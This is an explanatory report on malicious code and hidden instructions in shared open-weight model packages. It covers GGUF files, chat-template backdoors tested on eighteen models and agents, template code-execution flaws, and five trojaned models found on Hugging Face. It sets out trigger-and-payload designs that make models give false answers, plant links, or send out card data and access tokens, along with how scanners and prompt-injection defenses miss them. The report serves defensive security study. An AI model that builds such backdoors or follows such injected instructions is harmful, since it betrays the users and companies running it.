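# Malicious code in shared AI models and templates, and why checks before deployment miss it

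## What a shared model package contains and who handles it

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its trained weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. Most people get such models from a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download them. Hugging Face runs the largest. The download is a model package, which contains the weights, configuration files, a tokenizer, a chat template and sometimes program code. Other people then adapt, compress and republish the model, and the original is called the base model for their versions. Anyone who republishes a package can change any part of it, including the parts that are programs. A changed program can take control of the computer that loads the model or alter the model's answers.

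### From the developer to the company that runs it

A developer releases a model with seven billion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number. The weights alone fill about 14 gigabytes, more than many laptops and graphics cards can hold. A volunteer downloads the model, quantizes it (stores the weights at lower precision so that the model takes less memory) and uploads the result under their own account. A company that needs a version to fit its hardware finds that file and loads it in an inference engine, a program such as llama.cpp or Ollama that runs the model and feeds it requests.

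The volunteer's part is quick. The *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025) describes the steps for a model of this size. The volunteer runs a conversion script from the llama.cpp project, or uses a Hugging Face web service that does the same, chooses a setting that stores most of the weights in 4 bits and a few important groups in 6, and uploads the result. The report's converted model took about 70% less storage and kept over 90% of the original's task performance. The same reduction would shrink the 14-gigabyte model to a little over 4 gigabytes.

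Quantization rewrites nearly every number in the model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains the common method, which divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale. Each weight is stored as a small whole number called a code, which has sixteen possible values if it is 4 bits long. The engine multiplies the code by the scale to recover an approximate weight, so a code of 5 and a scale of 0.02 give 0.10 where the original might have been 0.104. The conversion program searches for the scale that produces the least error, and the result can depend on the compiler and processor. The company therefore cannot check the volunteer's file by comparing it byte for byte with the developer's. If the developer provides a cryptographic signature, it covers the original weights, not the converted ones.

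Shared model repositories often lack the details someone would need to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 (GGUF is the single-file format that llama.cpp and Ollama use). Of the 198 that contained a usable file, from 61 publishers, none recorded the full build environment, and only 19 had descriptions that gave the llama.cpp release.

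Often there is no sign that anyone tested the file, either. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on programming tasks and found seven that each solved at most six of 164. They produced text at normal speed, but the text was useless. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got identical tensors (the arrays that hold the weights), so the quantization itself had ruined them, not later corruption. Neither the library's pages nor the files' metadata recorded a functional test, and the same five files were still available, unchanged, in October. These failures were accidental, but a file that fails almost every task is far easier to notice than one that misbehaves only in response to a particular phrase.

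Developers typically release full-precision weights and leave the conversion to others, including volunteers. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. They put GGUF's share of quantized distributions at roughly 89.5%. The repositories contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates, so most publishers evidently reuse a template that someone else wrote. Three months earlier, Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* had counted 156,838 GGUF models from more than 2,500 accounts, but only about 219,000 files. The repository figures are consistent, but the file figures are too far apart for three months of growth and probably reflect different ways of counting.

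More than one person may also handle a package before a user downloads it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face to models at least two derivations removed from an original. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which tracks models released without the usual refusals, found that other people repackaged each original 2.4 times on average. One account's 192 originals became roughly 1,800 compressed copies. Removing an original leaves its copies in place, and this would also be true if the package contained something harmful.

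### Data, settings and programs

The parts of a package differ in what the loading software does with them.

| Part | What it holds | What the software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Billions of numbers in named tensors | Reads them as data, if the format is safetensors or GGUF |
| config.json | Number of layers, vocabulary size and other settings | Reads it as data and uses it to choose the code that builds the model |
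| Tokenizer | A vocabulary and rules for cutting text into tokens, the numbered pieces that a model processes | Reads it as data |
| Chat template | A small program, usually in the templating language Jinja2 | Runs it on every chat request |
| Python files (optional) | Code for model designs that the library does not include | Executes them, if the user allows it |

The weights were once the most obvious danger, because the traditional PyTorch format relies on pickle, a Python format that can run code when a file is opened. Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace it. According to the format's documentation on docs.rs, a safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the raw numbers follow. An optional metadata entry can hold only pairs of text strings. The file contains nothing to execute,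 and PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading one cannot run arbitrary code. Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading and running models, uses the safetensors version whenever the package has one.

That guarantee covers only the weight file. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found three libraries that took settings from a package's metadata and passed them to a function that called whatever the settings named. Harmless-looking text in config.json, or in the metadata of a safetensors file, could then start a program, so whether a settings file is "plain data" depends on the software that reads it.

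Python files contain code directly. Transformers includes code for the common model designs, but a new design may need its own, which the developer ships in the package. The setting trust_remote_code decides whether that code may run. If the user has not set it, Transformers stops and prompts the user, and the prompt reproduced in a llama.cpp commit message shows "no" as the default answer. Setting it to true skips the prompt. The setting grants permission without checking the code, which can then do whatever the user's account can do. Hugging Face's *Loading models* also advises users to name a specific revision of the package, so that the publisher's later edits don't reach them. This doesn't protect against code that was malicious from the start.

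Transformers used to run custom text-generation code from a folder on the user's own disk without requiring the user's approval, because it treated the folder as trusted. This exposed companies that download a package first and load it from disk later. A commit shown on SemanticDiff extends the trust_remote_code requirement to such folders.

### What a chat template does

A language model continues a single sequence of tokens, so software must first combine the messages in a conversation into one piece of text, with markers that show who is speaking. The program that does this is called the chat template.

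Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* gives a harmless example that is a few lines long. The template loops over the messages and, for each one, writes a marker containing the sender's role, a new line, the message, and an end mark. After the last message, it checks whether the software has requested a reply and, if so, writes a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

For example, a template of this kind could receive two messages from Hugging Face's *Chat templates*. The system message, which sets the model's general behavior, tells it to be a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate. The user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model receives both messages as a single text that ends with the assistant marker: the system marker, the pirate instruction, an end mark, the user marker, the helicopter question, another end mark and the assistant marker. The most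 natural continuation is a pirate's answer, which the model then writes.

The company cannot discard the template, because the model needs the markers it learned in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but learned different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the other's. Templates have also grown longer, and one that handles tools (functions the model can ask other software to run) can exceed 100 lines. A template has access to the whole conversation and can contain conditions, so the template language allows "if the user mentions this word, add that sentence" in the same way it allows "if the conversation has a system message, format it this way."

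According to AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, the chat template can be in its own file, chat_template.jinja or chat_template.json, or inside tokenizer_config.json. A GGUF file also contains its own copy. Hodgkinson points out that this copy can differ from the template on the repository's page, and that the engine silently applies the one in the file.

### Inside a GGUF file

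The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, sets out a file that a program reads from front to back:

- **Header.** Four bytes spell GGUF. Then come the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries.
- **Metadata.** Each entry has a key, a type and a value. The entries cover the model's design, its tokenizer and, under the key tokenizer.chat_template, the entire chat template as one string.
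- **Tensor table.** For each tensor, the table gives the name, dimensions, number type and position of the data.
- **Weights.** After some padding, the numbers themselves fill the rest of the file.

The tensor table gives positions relative to the start of the weights section, not the start of the file. Someone can therefore put a longer template in the metadata, which shifts the weights within the file but doesn't change them. A check of the weights alone would find nothing wrong.

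The metadata has fields for naming the base model, its author and the person who quantized it, but the publisher fills these in as ordinary text, and nothing in the format checks them. The template is near the front of the file, so an inspector can read it without downloading the whole file. Hodgkinson read the metadata of GGUF files by fetching about the first 20 megabytes of each.

### Kinds of tampering and when they act

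A backdoor is hidden behavior that stays inactive until a chosen condition, called the trigger, is met. The payload is the instruction or program that the attacker wants carried out. Fogel and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose template adds a hidden instruction whenever an ordinary phrase, the trigger, appears in the task. The hidden instruction is the payload, and it tells the model to add password-stealing code to the application it is building.

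Tampering with a package can do three different things:

- **Run code on the host machine.** A pickle file, a Python file or a misused setting starts the attacker's program, with the rights of whoever loaded the model. The model's answers may stay perfectly normal.
- **Steer the model with instructions.** The weights are untouched, but the model reads text that neither the user nor the company wrote. The damage depends on what the company lets the model do: a chatbot can mislead, while an agent with tools can send data or change files.
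- **Train behavior into the weights.** Here there is no suspicious text or code to find, only numbers. A volunteer who quantizes such a model honestly may pass the behavior on without knowing it.

A chat template normally only adds text to a model's input, but some have been able to run code. The library llama-cpp-python once ran templates without a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the machine, so a malicious template could execute code on the machine. The maintainers fixed this in 2024. The fix doesn't stop malicious templates that only add text, because adding text is what templates are designed to do.

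The timing of tampering matters as much as the kind, because it determines what a tester can see. Code in a pickle file typically runs on loading, before the model has answered anything, so by the time anyone tests the model on the company's ordinary machines, the code has already run there. Other tampering acts on every request. In Hodgkinson's deliberately crude example, the template adds to every prompt an instruction to include a fixed default password whenever someone asks for a login system. Anyone who prints the finished prompt will see the instruction, even though the model acts on it only when the subject comes up. A template that checks for the trigger itself is harder to catch, because without the trigger it produces the same prompt as a clean template. Behavior built into the weights can be constant or depend on a trigger, and printing the prompt doesn't reveal either kind.

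### What a review usually covers

Before deployment, a company would usually rely on the hub's malware scan, a look at the model's page and some benchmark tests.

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the hub runs every file through the open-source antivirus program ClamAV at each commit and warns visitors if any file looks unsafe. If a file has no badge, its scan may be pending or may have failed. For pickle files, the hub also lists the outside functions they would import and highlights suspicious ones. Cisco has announced that ClamAV can now detect pickle exploits in common model files, so Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* is out of date in saying that ClamAV does not cover them. The hub has also added scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog because, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, some model formats can run code when they load. A chat template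 that only adds a sentence does not fit that description, and Fogel and colleagues found that the hub's pipeline treats templates as trusted configuration. Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan is not foolproof and leaves the final judgment to the user.

The model's page shows who published the package, what they say about it and how many people have downloaded it. Users tend to read a high download count as a sign of safety, although it only shows that many others chose the same package. The page may also leave out information users need to judge the risk. Unit 42 noted in early 2026 that Hugging Face did not make it easy for users to see the metadata involved in the three vulnerabilities Unit 42 reported.

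Benchmarks run the model, but only on a fixed set of ordinary questions. Patodiya's screen of 15 programming tasks needs about 30 seconds of generation per file and is good at finding broken conversions. But code that runs on loading has already run before the first question is asked, and a triggered backdoor will not affect the score unless one of the questions contains the trigger.

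## Chat templates that add hidden instructions: experiments on eighteen models

In July 2025 Pillar Security, which sells security tools for AI systems, showed that the chat template on a model's hub page can be harmless while the one inside the downloaded GGUF file contains hidden instructions. A company that reads only the template on the page would miss them.

### A clean template on the page, an altered one in the file

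A repository of quantized models usually holds several GGUF files, one for each level of compression, and every file has its own copy of the template. Hugging Face's page displayed only the first file's copy, which represents the others only if they all match. In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, Fogel (2025) pointed out that an attacker could put a clean template in the first file and an altered one in a 4-bit version. A careful user would read the clean template and then download the file with the altered one. To notice the difference, the user would have to open each file's metadata.

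Fogel built the demonstration on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. When a request involved HTML, the altered template added an instruction to include a malicious script in the web page the model was writing. The model answered other requests, such as one for a joke, as usual. Phi-4-mini needs a custom template to call tools, so anyone who found the right file would expect unfamiliar lines in it. Fogel considered models with simple templates less exposed, because inference engines often recognize those templates and apply a built-in one instead.

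Some users never see a template. LM Studio, a desktop program for finding and running local models, did not show templates in its model search and applied whatever template the file contained without asking the user to confirm.

The demonstration covered one model and did not include a success rate. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) describes how Pillar and Fujitsu Research of Europe then tested whether the attack worked on other models and inference engines. They ran about 72,000 queries on eighteen models. The number of tampered templates already in circulation remained unknown.

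### One rule and four conditions

The altered template in this larger study follows a simple rule. Call the original template T, the conversation m, the trigger t and the hidden instruction p. The altered template T′ then works like this:

- T′(m) = T(m) if the user's message does not contain t.
- T′(m) = T(p + m) if it does, where p + m is the same conversation with p placed ahead of the system prompt.

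Suppose a library runs Llama-3.1-8B and a visitor asks who wrote *1984*. The original and altered templates produce identical prompts, and the model names George Orwell. If the visitor adds the trigger phrase "please answer precisely," the original template just passes those words to the model. The altered template also inserts an instruction, ahead of the library's own, to give plausible but incorrect answers. In the researchers' test, the model then named Aldous Huxley.

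The extra code takes fewer than ten lines, in a template that may have hundreds. Each model family marks its messages differently, so Fogel and colleagues adapted the lines to each format. Where a format has no system section, they put the instruction directly before the user's message. They did not change the weights, and they assumed an attacker who can only edit a file and publish it, and cannot break into the victim's systems or exploit any bug in the template engine.

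The eighteen models came from seven families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Phi, GPT-OSS and Aya Expanse) and ranged from one billion to 72 billion parameters. The experiments tested each model under four conditions, using the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger phrase. The original template with the trigger shows whether the phrase alone changes the answers, and the altered template without the trigger shows what an ordinary benchmark would measure.

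### Wrong answers and planted links

The first experiment used factual questions from SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset, with 500 questions per model in each condition. On average, the models answered 89.6% correctly with the original template and no trigger, but only 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. Results in the second condition ranged from 0.2% (one question in 500) for Llama-3.1-70B to 67.6% for Qwen3-4B.

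The examples suggest that readers would struggle to spot the wrong answers, which accuracy alone doesn't show. One model said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. It also said that the capital of Australia was Sydney. The wrong answers changed only the fact and kept the same sentence structure and confident tone.

In the two conditions meant to look normal, accuracy changed by at most 1.7 percentage points on average, and by 6 points for the model with the largest change. Without the trigger, the model receives identical text under both templates, so any difference there must come from variation between runs. The identical input is better evidence of concealment than the accuracy scores.

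The second experiment tested whether an altered template could make models include a web address chosen by the attacker. The trigger was "include references if relevant," a phrase that makes a link in the answer look natural. The address appeared as a visible link, inside an HTML comment that a browser doesn't display, or encoded as a string of letters and digits that a simple search for the address would miss. Average success rates were about 91% for visible links, 81% for HTML comments and two-thirds for encoded addresses. No model produced the address without both the altered template and the trigger.

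The figures for visible links are more reliable than those for the hidden and encoded forms. Fogel and colleagues report testing 200 prompts per model for the hidden form and 100 for the encoded form, yet every hidden rate is a multiple of 5 percentage points and every encoded rate is a multiple of 20. This pattern would be very unlikely with so many independent prompts. The attack clearly works in these forms, but the rates are probably less precise than the published confidence intervals imply.

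The choice of inference engine made little difference. The researchers repeated both experiments with one Llama, one Qwen and one Mistral model on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. When the trigger was present, accuracy was below 10% in all twelve combinations. The success rate for planting links differed from the llama.cpp result by about 4 percentage points on average and 9 at most. This is expected, because every engine has to apply the template for the model to work properly.

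### Agents that can act

Because an agent can send money or messages as well as mislead a reader with a wrong answer, Fogel and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to complete tasks in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel settings. The trigger was again an ordinary request, this time to complete the task carefully. The hidden instruction redirected the agent toward the attacker's goal, such as paying an account the attacker had chosen.

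GPT-OSS-20B carried out the attacker's goal in 68.9% of triggered episodes, Mistral-8B in 60.9%, and Qwen3-8B in only 19.2%. Without the trigger, no model's rate exceeded 0.8% in any setting. Results also varied by task. Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's goal in 78.6% of banking episodes but only 22.3% of travel episodes.

The attack noticeably reduced the share of users' tasks that GPT-OSS-20B completed, from 54.4% with the original template to 34.0%, because the model was working on the attacker's task instead. All three models also did 3 to 7 points worse with the altered template when the trigger was absent. The researchers attribute this to variation between runs, which is plausible because the input text was the same.

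To find out why Qwen3-8B resisted, the researchers read through the failed attacks on it. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and in about 46% of the failures that reasoning covered only the user's task, not the hidden instruction. In another 28%, the model reached its token limit before calling any tool. In 15%, it tried to make the payment but garbled the account number, a string of repeated digits, so the attempt didn't count. It rarely refused. When an attack succeeded, the reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction and gave it priority.

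Fogel and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-8B's low figure is an accident of how the model works, not a safety property. They expect that a more explicit instruction, with the details of the tool call already filled in, would largely close the gap with the other two models. Mistral-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had received instructions of that kind, so the three results aren't directly comparable. The researchers did not report running the same version on Qwen3-8B, and their prediction remains untested. Even so, a company shouldn't rely on a model overlooking a hidden instruction, because an attacker can rewrite it.

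### A browser agent and a coding agent

In the first of two demonstrations, an agent running Qwen3-14B shopped at a mock online store. The altered template reacted to the labels of the payment fields, which enter the agent's input when a checkout page loads, so the user never had to type a trigger phrase. The agent sent six fields, including the card number, expiry date and security code, to a server the researchers controlled. The card data was fake.

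The researchers ran the demonstration four times with a purchase and three times with a shopping task that never reached the checkout. The three runs without a checkout sent nothing. This alone is weak evidence, because an agent that leaked data 60% of the time would still leak nothing in three runs about one time in sixteen. The template itself gives a stronger reason to expect this result, since it adds nothing until the payment labels appear. The demonstration also skipped one step of a real attack, because the researchers gave the server the altered template as a separate file at startup instead of having the engine read it from the GGUF file.

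The second demonstration used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with a model called CodeScout-14B. When the developer asked the agent to make an application production-ready, the template added an instruction for the model to insert a script into the web page. The script then sent out an access token for the developer's editing environment and session data from an analytics tool. The experiment had five runs with the contaminated application and five with a clean one, which is enough to show that such an attack is possible but not to estimate how often it would succeed in ordinary use.

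### Why defenses and scans did not stop it

Companies that run agents already worry about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads. To see whether the usual defenses would help, Fogel and colleagues ran the same three models on Agent Security Bench, which includes several of them. Delimiters mark off the user's request in the input. Instructional prevention tells the model to ignore commands that don't come from the user. The "sandwich" defense repeats the user's task after a tool's output. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

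| Model | Original template, no trigger | Altered template with trigger | With delimiters | With instructional prevention | With sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 1.7% | 83.0% | 78.7% | 36.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.2% | 33.5% | 29.5% | 23.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.2% | 15.8% | 11.5% | 17.5% | 16.3% |

The attack was less effective on two of the models in this test. With GPT-OSS-20B, 17.2% of runs counted as successes even without an attack, so the altered template and trigger added only about 16 percentage points.

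Delimiters and the sandwich defense barely helped. They are designed for hostile text in the user's message or a tool's output, and they work by making the model treat that text as less important. But the template runs after the application has assembled its messages, including any defenses, and passed them to the engine. It then writes the attacker's instruction into the system section, which models learn to treat as the most authoritative part of the input. Delimiters around the user's request don't affect this instruction because it is outside them.

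Instructional prevention did better, cutting the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B by more than half and also helping GPT-OSS-20B, though it did nothing for Qwen3-8B. It probably worked better because it tells the model to distrust extra commands wherever they appear. But it is one instruction competing with another, and the attack still succeeds 36% of the time, too often to consider it controlled.

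Filters outside the model can also miss these attacks. A filter on incoming messages checks the user's text before the template adds to it. A filter on the output could block an unfamiliar web address or a payment to a new account, but it has no pattern that would match a false statement about Tesla's father.

The researchers then tested Hugging Face's checks by uploading two tampered GGUF files, a Mistral model that gave wrong answers and a Qwen model that planted links. Neither file triggered a warning from the malware scan, the check for unsafe file formats, the search for leaked passwords and keys, or the commercial scanners. The researchers say they removed the tampered material immediately after recording the result.

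The scanners missed these templates because they check for malware and for files that run code, while the tests and added sentences in the templates also appear in legitimate ones. The researchers did not try to disguise their additions, and anyone who compared the altered template with the developer's original would have seen the new lines. They think the problem is that nobody makes this comparison.

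Pillar had reported the problem to Hugging Face on June 6, 2025, before publishing its first demonstration. Hugging Face asked for more information, then replied on June 13 that the problem was how the site displayed templates, not a vulnerability. It said it planned no immediate change but would consider the report in future designs. LM Studio received a report on June 20 and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing models and choosing ones they trust.

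Hugging Face has a point, because its site worked the way its engineers had built it. LM Studio's answer is harder to defend, because users can't review a template that the program doesn't show them, and the hub's page could show them the wrong one.

### BadTemplate: the same idea without a hidden condition

A second group, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, tested a simpler version of the attack in *BadTemplate*. Their template adds the same sentence to the system prompt on every request. The sentence is an instruction to classify text in a certain way if it contains a trigger word or phrase, so the model, rather than the template, checks for the trigger.

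BadTemplate is easier to find because its added sentence is in every finished prompt, as in Hodgkinson's default-password example. The model also reads that sentence on ordinary requests, which could affect its normal performance.

Wang and colleagues tested six open models on five text-classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones or sorting news stories by topic. The trigger was either the meaningless string "cf" or the sentence "I watched this movie." An attack succeeded if the model put a text containing the trigger into the attacker's chosen category. Some of the texts belonged in that category anyway, so the baseline success rate is 50% for a task with two categories, 25% for one with four and about 7% for one with fourteen.

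With the single-word trigger, the attack can be nearly perfect, but not on every model and task. Llama-3.1-70B reached 99.6% on film reviews, 100% on spam messages and 93.9% on the task with fourteen categories, but only 35.6% on Amazon product reviews, up from a starting point of 16.7%. Mistral-Small did no better than its starting point on the Amazon reviews, and Phi-3.5-mini fell slightly below its starting point on film reviews.

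Without the trigger, accuracy usually stayed within a few points of the original and sometimes rose. The one striking exception was Mistral-Small, whose accuracy on spam messages fell from 77.3% to 51.8%, little better than guessing. An ordinary benchmark would have revealed the problem, but a template that adds nothing until the trigger appears avoids this risk of detection.

The group also tried three models that it classed as closed: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers could not change these models' templates, so they typed the malicious sentence into the system prompt themselves. Success rates were between 91% and 100% on every task. This shows that the models would follow such a sentence, but it does not show that an attacker could insert it.

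Further tests on Llama-3.1-70B support Fogel and colleagues' choice of where to put the instruction. On all five tasks, it worked better in the system section than in the user's message. It also worked better at the start of the system prompt than at the end. The researchers gave each model several worked examples of the classification task, which probably helped the attack, since both normal accuracy and attack success were lower without them.

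Hugging Face's scans also missed BadTemplate, so Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect it. They asked GPT-4o about each of 40 malicious templates five times and got a correct warning in 15 of the 200 answers. GPT-4o never flagged a clean template. Most of the warnings concerned templates whose target category had a name such as "World" or "Health care," which looks out of place in a chat template. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. But detection is difficult because an instruction to classify certain reviews as positive isn't harmful in itself, so an inspector has to know whether the person running the model wanted it there.

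### Are more obedient models more exposed?

Both groups suggest that the attack gets more effective as models get better at following instructions. They argue that the hidden instruction appears where legitimate instructions appear, so the model follows it as it was trained to. The attack doesn't need to confuse the model or exploit a flaw in its training. If so, training that makes a model more helpful would also make it more useful to whoever controls the template.

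Fogel and colleagues support this by comparing their results with scores on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that tests when models refuse unsafe requests. They call the relationship a correlation and say that it doesn't establish a cause, but even "correlation" overstates the evidence. The comparison lists five models, all with scores labeled high or very high, and planted links succeeded on all of them at least 92% of the time. Without any low-scoring models, the comparison can't show whether lower scores go with lower exposure. Refusal of unsafe requests is also an odd measure of obedience.

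The results for individual models are a better test. If larger models in a family follow instructions more reliably, they should give fewer correct answers when the hidden instruction is to answer incorrectly. The table shows each model's accuracy with the altered template and the trigger.

| Family | Accuracy under attack, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1 billion: 19.2%; 3 billion: 10.2%; 8 billion: 7.2%; 70 billion: 0.2% |
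| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion: 17.2%; 7 billion: 9.8%; 72 billion: 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion: 11.0%; 9 billion: 5.2%; 27 billion: 4.6% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion: 67.6%; 8 billion: 29.6% |

The pattern within each of these families fits the claim well. The same trend holds for visible links in the Llama models, where the success rate rose from 39% in the smallest model to 100% in the largest.

Results were less consistent across model families and tasks. Qwen 3 is newer than Qwen 2.5 but followed the instruction to give wrong answers much less often. Both Qwen 3 models still included the visible link every time, so they did not resist hidden instructions in general. Success with encoded links showed no clear trend with model size. The smallest Llama model succeeded 80% of the time, while the eight-billion-parameter one never did. In Wang and colleagues' product-review test, a seven-billion-parameter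 DeepSeek model followed the malicious sentence 78.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for Llama-3.1-70B.

Size is also an imperfect measure of how well a model follows instructions, because larger models know more, and a model has to know the right answer to avoid it reliably. A proper test would include some models that follow instructions badly, and would compare how well each model follows the hidden instructions with how well it follows harmless system instructions of similar difficulty. Until then, the safest reading is that a model has to be able to carry out the hidden instruction, and that more capable models usually can. Neither study gives any reason to think that a better model would protect the company that runs it.

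Defenders can also use the template's authority. Fogel and colleagues wrote a template that removes fake role markers from the user's message and labels the rest as untrusted. This template and a safety-minded system prompt together raised the average refusal rate on 100 malicious requests from about 61% to 73% across seven models, with almost no refusals of harmless questions. But Mistral refused no more often with the new template alone, and Llama 3.1 did better with the system prompt alone than with both.

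### When a template can run code

Before Pillar's demonstration, the known danger of chat templates was that a template could take over the machine. The maintainers of llama-cpp-python, a library that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, fixed this flaw in 2024. Patrick Peng had reported the flaw, CVE-2024-34359. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists its severity as 9.6 out of 10.

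NVD's *CVE-2024-34359 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how malicious code in a model file could run. When a program opened a GGUF file, the library read the chat template from the metadata and prepared it with Jinja2, without a sandbox. When the program later sent a conversation to the model, the library ran the template to build the prompt, including any malicious code in it.

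Jinja2 is a language for formatting text, but it is written in Python and its templates work with Python objects. Each object has internal attributes that describe its type, and a template can follow these from one object to another until it reaches functions that start other programs. Jinja2's sandbox prevents this by refusing access to the internal attributes. Ordinary templates never need them, so the maintainers could fix the vulnerability without breaking legitimate models.

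Developers have to make the fix separately in every program that runs templates, and they sometimes forget. In April 2026 CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published a warning about the same mistake in SGLang. The Hacker News (2026) credits researcher Stuart Beck with the discovery. The flaw affected reranking, in which a model sorts search results by how well they match a query. The malicious template had to contain a phrase that made SGLang treat the model as a certain type of reranker. The attacker's code ran at the first reranking request, when SGLang ran the template without a sandbox, and not when the victim loaded the file. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, versions before 0.5.11 are affected.

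Sandboxing is the right fix for these flaws, and every engine should have it, but it doesn't stop hidden instructions. A sandbox controls which operations a template may perform, such as reading an attribute or calling a function. A legitimate template might add a default greeting if the conversation has no system message, while a malicious one might add an order to lie if the user's message contains a certain phrase. Both perform a test and then write some text. The sandbox can't distinguish them because the difference lies in what the text means and whether the company wanted it.

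Fogel and colleagues' engine tests support this. Most of their experiments used llama.cpp, which processed templates with minja, a separate C++ implementation of the template language. The hidden instructions still worked, even though there were no Python objects for a template to exploit.

An engine could also forbid templates from searching the user's message for particular words. This would block the trigger test but break legitimate templates that search messages, for example to remove a model's earlier reasoning from a long conversation. It also would not stop BadTemplate, which adds the same sentence every time and relies on the model to look for the trigger.

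## Five malicious GGUF models found on Hugging Face in November 2026

At the start of 2026, there was no public evidence that anyone had used a chat template in a real attack. Hodgkinson, working for the data-analysis company Splunk, had surveyed the 156,838 GGUF models then listed on Hugging Face and found nothing malicious.

Many templates are copies, so removing duplicates left about 1,200 distinct records, and grouping those left roughly 50 templates for a person to read. Hodgkinson looked especially for files whose built-in template differed from the one on the model's page, as in Pillar's demonstration. The differences found were in style or structure, and usually meant that the publisher had adapted the template for another engine. Hodgkinson concluded that the attack was plausible but that nobody seemed to be using it yet.

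The survey covered only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which include the template but almost none of the weights and nothing after them. Those megabytes normally also include the tensor table, which shows where the file should end. Anyone can compare that point with the file's actual size to detect extra data without downloading it. Hodgkinson was looking for suspicious instructions and did not report making this comparison.

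A larger audit did find some tampered templates. It checked 192,032 repositories and flagged 28, according to the PyPI page for *c4nary*, an open-source template checker. In 24 of them, the template tried to run code on the user's machine. The other four changed the model's input when the conversation contained certain text, and one of these added an instruction to insert a link and keep the instruction secret. Judging by their names and contents, all 28 appeared to be tests or research. The audit checked one representative file from each repository, so it could have missed an altered template in another file.

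### Five models from two accounts

The first reported attacks came in November. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a November 26 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, done for a security project called Malspark. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these were GGUF repositories. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the scan analyzed 572,184 chat templates without running them.

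Düzgün found five malicious models, or about one in every 45,000 GGUF repositories. The account Mir2k had published two of them, and the account timdedid had published the other three. The true number may be higher, since a scan can miss a hidden instruction that resembles ordinary advice.

All five repositories advertised "uncensored" models, which people other than the original developer have altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 such models on the site in July. They suit an attacker because the original developer usually doesn't publish an uncensored version, so users expect to get one from a stranger.

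The five models had 2,428 downloads by November 27. The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Someone who downloads a model twice is counted twice, and an automated system that downloads it for every test run is counted each time.

Downloading or loading any of the five files did not run the attacker's code. The Mir2k models, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, could infect only Windows computers, and only if someone ran a command that the model printed. The timdedid models needed an agent with permission to run commands. The number of infected computers is unknown, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German site about AI.

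Düzgün treats the download count as an upper limit on the number of people affected. The true number could be higher, because a company can download a file once and distribute it to many employees, and Hugging Face's figure excludes copies on other sites.

### Mir2k: a program at the end of the file

Mir2k, a new account, created 14 repositories on November 22. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected developers to release, such as Qwen4-27B. The other two offered uncensored versions of a nine-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model and of a model called Inkling-2-Mini.

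Each file contained a working model followed by a Windows program of about 11.5 megabytes. The program did not interfere with the model because engines look up each tensor's position and size in the GGUF file's tensor table, then read that many bytes from that position. They never read past the last tensor, and they don't warn the user if the file continues.

Suppose the weights section of a file begins 10 million bytes from the start, and the last tensor ends 5 billion bytes into that section. The model then ends at byte 5,010,000,000. If the file is 5,021,500,000 bytes long, the last 11.5 million bytes are not part of the model. They make up about 0.2% of the file, too little to be noticeable in a download of that size.

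The bytes were on the user's disk but could not run on their own. At first, nothing in the package referred to them, and both models had clean chat templates when Mir2k uploaded them.

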